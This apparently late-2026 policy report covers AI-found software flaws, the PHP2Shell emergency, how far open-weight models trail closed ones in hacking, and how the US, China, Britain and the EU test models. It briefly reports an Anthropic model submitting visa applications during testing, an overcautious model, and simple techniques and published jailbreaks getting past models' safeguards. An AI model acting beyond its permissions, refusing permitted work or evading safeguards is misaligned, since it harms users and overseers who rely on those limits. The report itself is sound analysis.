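Restricted models have helped defenders find many software flaws. Anthropic says that by 22 May, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

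Open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, fixed flaws much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which found 6,202 serious flaws by its own estimate. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

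In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it "weird" that so few flaws had patches and objected to Anthropic withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Anthropic also pointed out that most reports were recent, and the software industry normally allows 90 days between discovery and disclosure.

That explanation was weaker by September, because the maintainers' 90 days had ended in August for flaws reported by 22 May. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities by that date, and maintainers had patched 97. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, found 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger in September, while Anthropic's dashboard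 showed 421. Even if all 421 fixes were for flaws reported by May, nearly three-quarters of those flaws still had no known patch. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true unpatched share may be lower.

Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. The headline counts therefore exaggerate the danger, and maintainers have to spend time sorting urgent reports from routine ones.

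Of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, 247 (9%) were withdrawn or duplicates. That fits quite well with Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were real, although maintainers had yet to settle most of the rest. Garrity doubted the claim because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, but that comparison is misleading because a fix takes much longer than a withdrawal.

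Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws already fixed, so it leaves out the hardest ones.

Companies repairing their own software moved faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. The speed of repair thus depended more on who controlled the code than on the strength of the model. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting patches installed.

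### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A flaw in PHP went through every stage of this process, from a missed warning to an incomplete repair. In 2024, auditors found that they could crash part of PHP and reported the problem as a way to take a website down. Mihail Kirov, one of the auditors, returned to the case in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. To reach the serious version of the flaw, the 2024 test needed three characters changed, 923 characters of filler added and a different type of server.

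A PHP developer fixing one of the auditors' findings saw signs of a deeper problem. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking software that depended on PHP. The security team made decisions by consensus, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) called the delay "a structural failure".

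On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began a new audit funded by OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that a Calif researcher, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, needed only 12 days to show that an intruder could take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and Google's Wiz team found it independently. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first report |
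|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the problem | 0 |
| 24 August | Wiz reports another way to attack | 13 |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to attack | 38 |
| 17 October | Observers see the first attempted attacks | 67 |
| 20 October, 15:00 UTC | The flaws' identification numbers circulate online | 70 |
| 21 October, 13:40 UTC | PHP releases patches | 71 |
| By 26 October | Attacks succeed against decoy servers | 76 |
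| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws | 100 |

The repair took about six times as long as the audit that led to it. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), it changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The PHP team also had many other reports to read. Since July it had published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated earlier ones or described something the team could not reproduce.

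Wiz's work was also partly a duplicate, and a clearinghouse that coordinated scanning might have prevented the duplication. But the repetition was somewhat useful, as the PHP Foundation said the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz together made the full impact clear.

The secret held until two days before the planned release. Then the identification numbers spread with a severity score of 10 out of 10 (the real score was 9.2). Calif accidentally published a video of its working attack, and on the morning of 21 October the company Chainguard released software containing the fix. PHP moved its own release forward and published it less than 23 hours after the leak. A volunteer prepared the packages that many people would install, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

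British and EU cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access to their sites. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) described "mass activity" soon after the release, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no mass exploitation by 26 October. Both reports can be right, because attackers can try thousands of servers automatically and fail on nearly all of them. The successful attacks were on decoys that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, so they prove that the method worked outside a laboratory but do not show how many real sites were compromised. It is also unclear whether the toll was low because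 the emergency measures worked or because the danger was smaller than people feared.

The attempts on 17 October are harder to explain because they came three days before the leak. Someone outside the group may have heard about the flaws or found them independently. The attempts could also have been a researcher's harmless tests, which might look much the same to an observer.

The October patches did not fully solve the problem. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported that the November release also had to address an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Another flaw became public two days after the October patches, and PHP scheduled its fix for 19 November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Attackers had 27 days to study the published flaw before an official patch was due.

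### When a head start helps

Suppose defenders find a flaw on day 0, release a patch on day *F*, and take another *I* days to install it. Attackers find the flaw themselves on day *H*, or learn about it from the patch on day *F* if that comes first, because they can compare the old code with the new. A machine is then exposed for *F* + *I* days minus the smaller of *H* and *F*. The table uses PHP's 71-day repair time, and its other figures are invented.

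| Situation | Patch ready (*F*) | Days to install (*I*) | Attackers find it (*H*) | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 14 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| PHP-length repair, short head start | 71 | 30 | 30 | 71 |
| Same repair, longer head start | 71 | 30 | 60 | 41 |
| Same repair, very long head start | 71 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Very long head start, quick installation | 71 | 5 | 90 | 5 |

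Each extra day of early access helps until the patch is ready. After that, only faster installation reduces the exposure. If the attempts on 17 October were real attacks, a PHP server updated 30 days after the release was exposed for 34 days.

Many owners wait much longer. The flaws affected every version of PHP since 2012, but the October release patched only four recent series. Unless a supplier adapted the patch, owners running an older series had to upgrade to a newer one, which can break a website.

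When a project lacks people to make repairs, early access only moves the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them. For example, a project that receives ten serious reports a month and can fix two would have 12 flaws fixed and 48 waiting after six months. A better model that doubled the number of reports would leave 108 waiting and still only 12 fixed. A second maintainer who worked as fast as the first would raise the number fixed to 24. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for defenders who lack resources, which will help projects find flaws, but the PHP Foundation credited its own funding with letting several people work on the repair full time.

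Installing patches in a hurry can also cause outages. In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA within a week. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its own. The NSA's outage is the only confirmed case, but it happened at an agency with far more technical staff than a hospital. An organisation can reduce the risk by installing a patch on a few machines first, though this leaves the others exposed a little longer.

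### Does faster release bring faster learning?

The PHP case gives the claim some support. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, Calif started its audit three weeks later, and a flaw that people had failed to understand for two years was on its way to a fix. Calif says it used only generally available models and that knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), however, says that OpenAI's programme gave open-source projects access to restricted cyber models. Both may be true of the programme as a whole, but Calif is better placed to know which models it used in its own audit. If Calif is right, attackers could have used the same model, and the defenders' head start came more from skill and secrecy than from restricted access.

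Early access to a model did not guarantee that developers would discover a problem either. PHP's developers had scanned the language with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model earlier in the year, but only the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz established how serious the problem was.

Releasing a model sooner does little to improve it unless users report the faults they find and developers fix them. If users encounter 100 different faults and report 10, and developers fix half of those, five faults get fixed. Doubling the number of faults users encounter, perhaps by releasing the model more widely, would raise that to ten. So would persuading users to report 20 of the original 100, without exposing anyone to new faults. The report of the 2024 PHP audit, published in April 2025, left the two relevant findings blank, with a promise of details once fixes were in place. The more serious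 one had received an identifier in 2024, but it was still unpublished in October 2026. The secrecy was reasonable at first, but for two years it kept hosting companies from asking what had happened to the fix.

Some harms are also permanent, so what developers learn from them comes too late to help the people harmed. Developers should learn about these dangers from tests and from attacks on simulated targets, even if that is slower.

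The first users may also be a poor guide to later ones. Glasswing's partners were mostly large organisations with their own security teams, so their success with Mythos was weak evidence of how a volunteer maintainer would cope with the same volume of reports. Trusted partners also have little reason to attack a model's safeguards. A developer would learn a good deal about the model's value to defenders from months of trouble-free use by 200 such organisations, but would still know almost nothing about how criminals would use it.

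## Comparing the United States with China, Britain and the European Union

How much the United States gains by holding back a dangerous model depends on how soon attackers can download an equally capable one. The strongest downloadable models of 2026 have come from Chinese companies, so the comparison starts with how far those companies are behind American ones.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

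CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025. It found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, although DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese AI. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, partly for political censorship. NIST reported that the model's answers matched about 26% of a set of Communist Party talking points.

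CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is especially useful because it gives the score on every test and explains the method (CAISI, 2026). CAISI ran nine tests in five fields and combined the results with a technique from school examinations. The technique gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when the model's ability equals the task's difficulty.

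CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, a model eight months older.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
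|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |

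The tests DeepSeek chose put the model only about two months behind. Both figures may be accurate for the tests used, but CAISI's deserves more weight. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and withheld two of the nine from developers, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those two.

The cost comparison had also changed since 2025. DeepSeek V4 cost less than the most similar American model on five of seven tests, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

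CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, covers a model that Z.ai, another Beijing company, released in June. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. It was still far from the frontier on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 got 21% of the available points, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview got 57%.

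GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose, even when testers used published jailbreaks. But when they gave it ten exploit-building tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals, so even safeguards that passed every test would have offered limited protection.

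British and American testers jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, and published the results on 23 July, a week after its launch (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

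Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and on 17 September CAISI described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, found that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had an interest in the result of that comparison, but CAISI's findings about GLM-5.2 are consistent with it.

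### Independent estimates of the gap

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first public closed model with an equal or higher score and counted the days between the two releases. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

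Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. By this measure, American companies trail China by about three months in open-weight models but lead in closed ones.

The research group Epoch AI uses its own indexes to track the gap between open-weight and closed models. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of four months in overall ability since January 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The gap is longer in hacking, where GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

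The British institute, AISI, has measured only hacking. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while open models had become more capable. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from 9 June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

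| Estimate | Model | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | Overall ability | 4 |
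| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on whole networks | About 5 |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall ability | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Training on public questions makes the gap look smaller, which may explain much of the difference between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four, both made in the same month.

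The gap does not appear on tests that every strong model passes, such as the mathematics tests. It is wider on long tasks, because a model that is slightly worse at each step is much less likely to finish 32 steps in a row. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, the first completes all 32 steps 72% of the time and the second only 19%.

Developers also improve some skills faster than others. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was competitive with the best American models at finding flaws but trailed them at building exploits. That difference matters a great deal to defenders because they can repair software almost as well from a list of flaws as from a set of working exploits, while attackers need the exploits.

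A constant gap in months can also mean a growing gap in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on task length and put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla calculated that closed models' task lengths were doubling every 5.5 months, so the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

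All of these estimates compare models available to the public or selected users. American developers have stronger models in-house, and Chinese developers may too, so the gap between their best models could be larger or smaller than estimated.

### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose an American developer restricts a model with a new hacking ability, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears *L* days later. Defenders with early access need *P* days to find the flaws this ability reveals, fix them and install the fixes. The restriction gives them useful protection for *P* or *L* days, whichever is shorter. If *P* is longer than *L*, they are exposed for the remaining *P* − *L* days.

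A reasonable current value for *L* is 148 days (4.9 months), the time from the release of Mythos 5 to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. This is in the lower half of AISI's range. The table also uses half this value, 74 days. The PHP figure combines the 71-day repair of October 2026 with 30 days for installation, and the other repair times are invented.

| What needs repair | Days needed (*P*) | Days exposed if *L* is 148 | Days exposed if *L* is 74 |
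|---|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| A PHP-length repair and a month to install it | 101 | 0 | 27 |
| An open-source project with too few maintainers | 240 | 92 | 166 |
| Hospital equipment that needs replacing | 540 | 392 | 466 |

Restricting the model for longer than 16 days adds no protection for the browser. The full lead is long enough for the PHP repair, but half of it would be 27 days too short. For the hospital, even the full lead covers little more than a quarter of the time needed. Money for new equipment, or disconnecting the old equipment from the internet, would help the hospital more than another month of restriction.

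These figures hold only if defenders get the model on the first day. A bank that waited 98 days, as large British banks had by mid-July, would have 50 days left of a 148-day lead. If the lead were 74 days, criminals would have an equivalent model before the bank did.

Publishing a fix can also end the protection early. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions they tried, at about $1,000 of computing each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. If a user visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla closed on 27 October.

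Withholding the best American model does nothing to prevent such an attack, because an older open-weight model is already good enough to carry it out. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them quickly. Firefox and Chrome both update weekly, which Ament and colleagues think may be too slow. Their similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so the danger varies a lot even between these two browsers.

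Companies that sell closed-source software are also exposed. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview used 21 patches to the core of Windows to build eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. Nobody has yet shown that an open-weight model can do this.

**Falling cost** lets more people use an ability once it is public. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If the cost of hacking falls at the same rate, the $1,000 Firefox attack will cost about $350 after 148 days and about $77 after a year.

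The British institute's prices are close to that trend. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. That is a 2.5-fold fall, and a 13-fold annual rate implies a 2.4-fold fall over four months. The difference was larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $0.28 per task, about one forty-fifth of the $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in the December tests cost about $42 each, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

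Defenders pay these lower prices too. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An open-weight model may be the first strong defensive tool available to a small firm that no American developer has chosen as a trusted partner.

**Theft** could end the lead at any time. If thieves had a 5% chance each month of stealing and using a restricted model's weights, the chance of a theft within 148 days would be about 22%. The average lead would fall only from 4.9 months to about 4.3, but that average is misleading because a foreign intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model secret, and defenders would go on planning as if they had the full five months.

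**Copying a model's answers**, or distillation, helps rivals catch up without stealing anything. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder thought Kimi K3's weak hacking results supported the accusation. A distilled model learns what the copied answers contain, and American safeguards block most answers about exploits. Restricting a model also keeps its answers from most people who would copy them, which may lengthen *L* a little. In this case, though, Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 about three months after K3's weights were due.

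*L* also depends on whichever developer publishes first. At least seven Chinese companies produce strong models and release them with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026). Persuading one of them to wait achieves little if the others still release theirs.

### How China, the European Union and Britain test models

China requires approval before launch, but mostly tests the content of a model's answers. Under the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before it opens to the public in mainland China. A 2024 technical standard requires the developer to test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions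 and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

The limit on refusing permitted questions is a good idea that American policy lacks. It would have exposed Fable 5's overcautious safeguards. But answers to a question bank cannot show whether a model can break into a company's network, and developers can train their models to reach a public pass mark.

Approval in China can take months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 168 days later. The rules took effect during that wait, so it is a poor guide to later approval times.

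Publishing weights for developers around the world is different from running a public chatbot in China, and can be much faster. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and planned to publish its weights 12 days later, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

The European Union places duties on developers but does not require them to get its approval before releasing a model. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Every developer of such a model must publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer of a model in this category must notify the Commission within two weeks, run tests that include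 attacks on the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the EU's rules. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each new high-risk model, normally by the time of release. They assess the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. This list is broader than the American one. The EU's duties for high-risk models also cover open-weight models, which the White House framework does not. But the EU would struggle to enforce these duties against a Chinese developer with no European office.

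The code also has the clearest process for learning from failures. Developers must make an initial report within 2 days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for certain other serious harms. American developers have no comparable federal deadline.

Some American products have reached Europe late. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users on 21 March 2023 and to EU users on 13 July, 114 days later, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. OpenAI released its video generator Sora on 9 December 2024 and in the EU 81 days later. Both delays came before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, and British users waited just as long for Sora although Britain had no such law. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether the AI Act itself delays releases, and privacy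 law explains the Bard delay better. In 2026, Europeans waited for Mythos because of decisions by Anthropic and the American government.

Britain relies on access and expertise. UK AISI cannot block a release, and it tests closed models by agreement with their developers. In return for this limited authority, it has been able to publish a lot, including the setup error in its test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared 34 days after Moonshot published the weights.

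| | Time to a result | Soundness | Effect on release | Learning from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to 30 days for a covered model | Secret hacking benchmark, with few published results for American models | Voluntary review, though export controls can stop a model | Developers' voluntary reports |
| China | 168 days in one early case | Public pass marks, mainly for content | No public service without a filing | Providers must correct and report illegal content |
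| European Union | The developer's report is normally due by release | Broad list of dangers, but developers do most of the testing | No prior approval, with fines for breaking the rules | Incident deadlines of 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Britain | 7 and 34 days after launch or weights for two Chinese models | Realistic network tests with published limits | None by law | Published accounts of tests and of the institute's own incident |

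The American approach gives outsiders the least to check and the British approach gives them the most, though Britain's findings matter only if a developer or another government acts on them. American officials could publish test conditions, as UK AISI does, and ask developers to accept the EU code's deadlines for reporting incidents. Neither change would delay a release or require adopting the EU's fines.

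### What rivalry does to testing

Competition with China has shortened the time for tests. It was among the objections raised before the United States cut its review from 90 days to 30, but the test of Kimi K3 is better evidence of how a short deadline affects the quality of testing.

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after the launch. The British and American testers published their results in seven days, which warned defenders before people could run the model on their own servers. Working this quickly made the results less certain. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They labelled the results preliminary and gave K3 a wider margin of error than the other models. Publishing early was sensible because a rough estimate before the weights came out was more useful than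 a precise one a month later.

Rivalry also draws attention towards hacking and military uses. The joint test of K3 covered only cyber abilities, as did CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3. However, CAISI's longer study of GLM-5.2 included tests of biology safeguards and of whether attackers could hijack the model through a planted email or document, a danger for ordinary businesses. Lack of time may therefore explain the narrow tests just as well as a preoccupation with security does.

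CAISI now regularly tests rivals' products, partly because open weights make this easy. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers without needing an agreement with Z.ai. It would have needed one if the model were closed.

A government office could choose tests that favour its own country's companies. CAISI reduced this risk by fixing its list of tests in advance, and its four-month estimate for GLM-5.2's hacking ability matches the one the British institute reached with short tasks. Its eight-month figure for DeepSeek also fits the independent finding about private benchmarks. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, including that DeepSeek costs less and that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other open-weight models.

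Since the June halt to CAISI's publications, CAISI has published reports on Chinese models and almost none on American ones. Its studies of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all appeared after the halt. The GLM-5.2 report included CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison. A hospital choosing between two American models would learn more if CAISI published reports on both countries' models.

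Two Chinese companies have shown restraint despite competition. One of them, Z.ai, warned in August that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The Next Web reported in October, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the new model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

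The later tests suggest that neither step made much difference to attackers. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the British networks and refused none of the tasks. It might have done even better if Moonshot hadn't removed attack material, so that decision may have left it unable to carry out some attacks. But removing this material doesn't remove the hacking ability that comes with general programming skill.

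Moonshot's choice still weakens the argument that any American caution gives China an advantage. The company accepted a lower score on a test that customers could see, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in December.

The United States and China have discussed AI, but those talks have not led to a shared testing system. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting set up a way to exchange test results.

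Agreeing on timing would be easier than sharing secret hacking tasks. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot waited 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American and Chinese developers promised to wait that long and gave testers access in the meantime, defenders would get a warning before the model became impossible to withdraw, and neither government would have to share secrets.

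## Choosing rules for review: voluntary, mandatory or none

A rule for reviewing frontier models has to specify who decides on a release, what standard they apply, how long they have, where a developer can appeal, and what happens if time runs out. The current executive order leaves the decision to the developer and gives the government up to 30 days, but it has no public standard, no appeal and no rule for a missed deadline.

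### Leaving review voluntary

The simplest federal rule is no review at all. Aaron Poynton warns that voluntary reviews come to be expected, which is an argument for this option. Developers would still be subject to export controls and to state laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these state laws. But officials who had never tested a model would have little basis for judging a warning that it was dangerous, and they could still shut it down, as they did in June.

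The administration prefers voluntary review and continued to do so through the autumn, although the President's tone changed several times. On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later, six developers signed the White House accord. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord's four points centre on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation. The President called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

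On 4 October, the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relayed a report that the force would have 120 days to study the technology's risks and opportunities. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The force's leaders warned all AI companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated.

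The force adopted a charter on 15 October that sets a deadline of 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force had commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". This scope is much broader than the executive order's hacking threshold. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

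In early November, the President told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means promises by companies, and the force's work so far fits that reading.

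At a meeting with the six companies in early December, the force attached dates to the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

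The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have 43 days before the force's time runs out, so the force may well give its advice without seeing a completed audit.

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, identified the main weakness of this approach when he described the government's handling of releases as an "informal" licensing regime. A formal licence is a burden, but the applicant usually gets a published standard, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. A company that submits to an informal regime bears much of the same burden without those protections. It may refuse in theory, but few companies would want to try after the June withdrawal and the GPT-5.6 preview. Ball did favour some regulation, and in April had written an article for *The Economist* headed "No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch".

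People who want much stricter rules agree with Ball's description. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, rejects the complaint that compulsory vetting would give the government a veto over releases: "That is already the status quo." The White House denies this and says companies need no permission. The critics' evidence consists mainly of two episodes in one month, although those involved the country's two leading developers.

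Voluntary review has the advantage of being easy to change. The White House cut the draft order's 90 days to 30 in two weeks, while a number set by statute might remain for years after it stopped making sense.

### Three proposals for compulsory review

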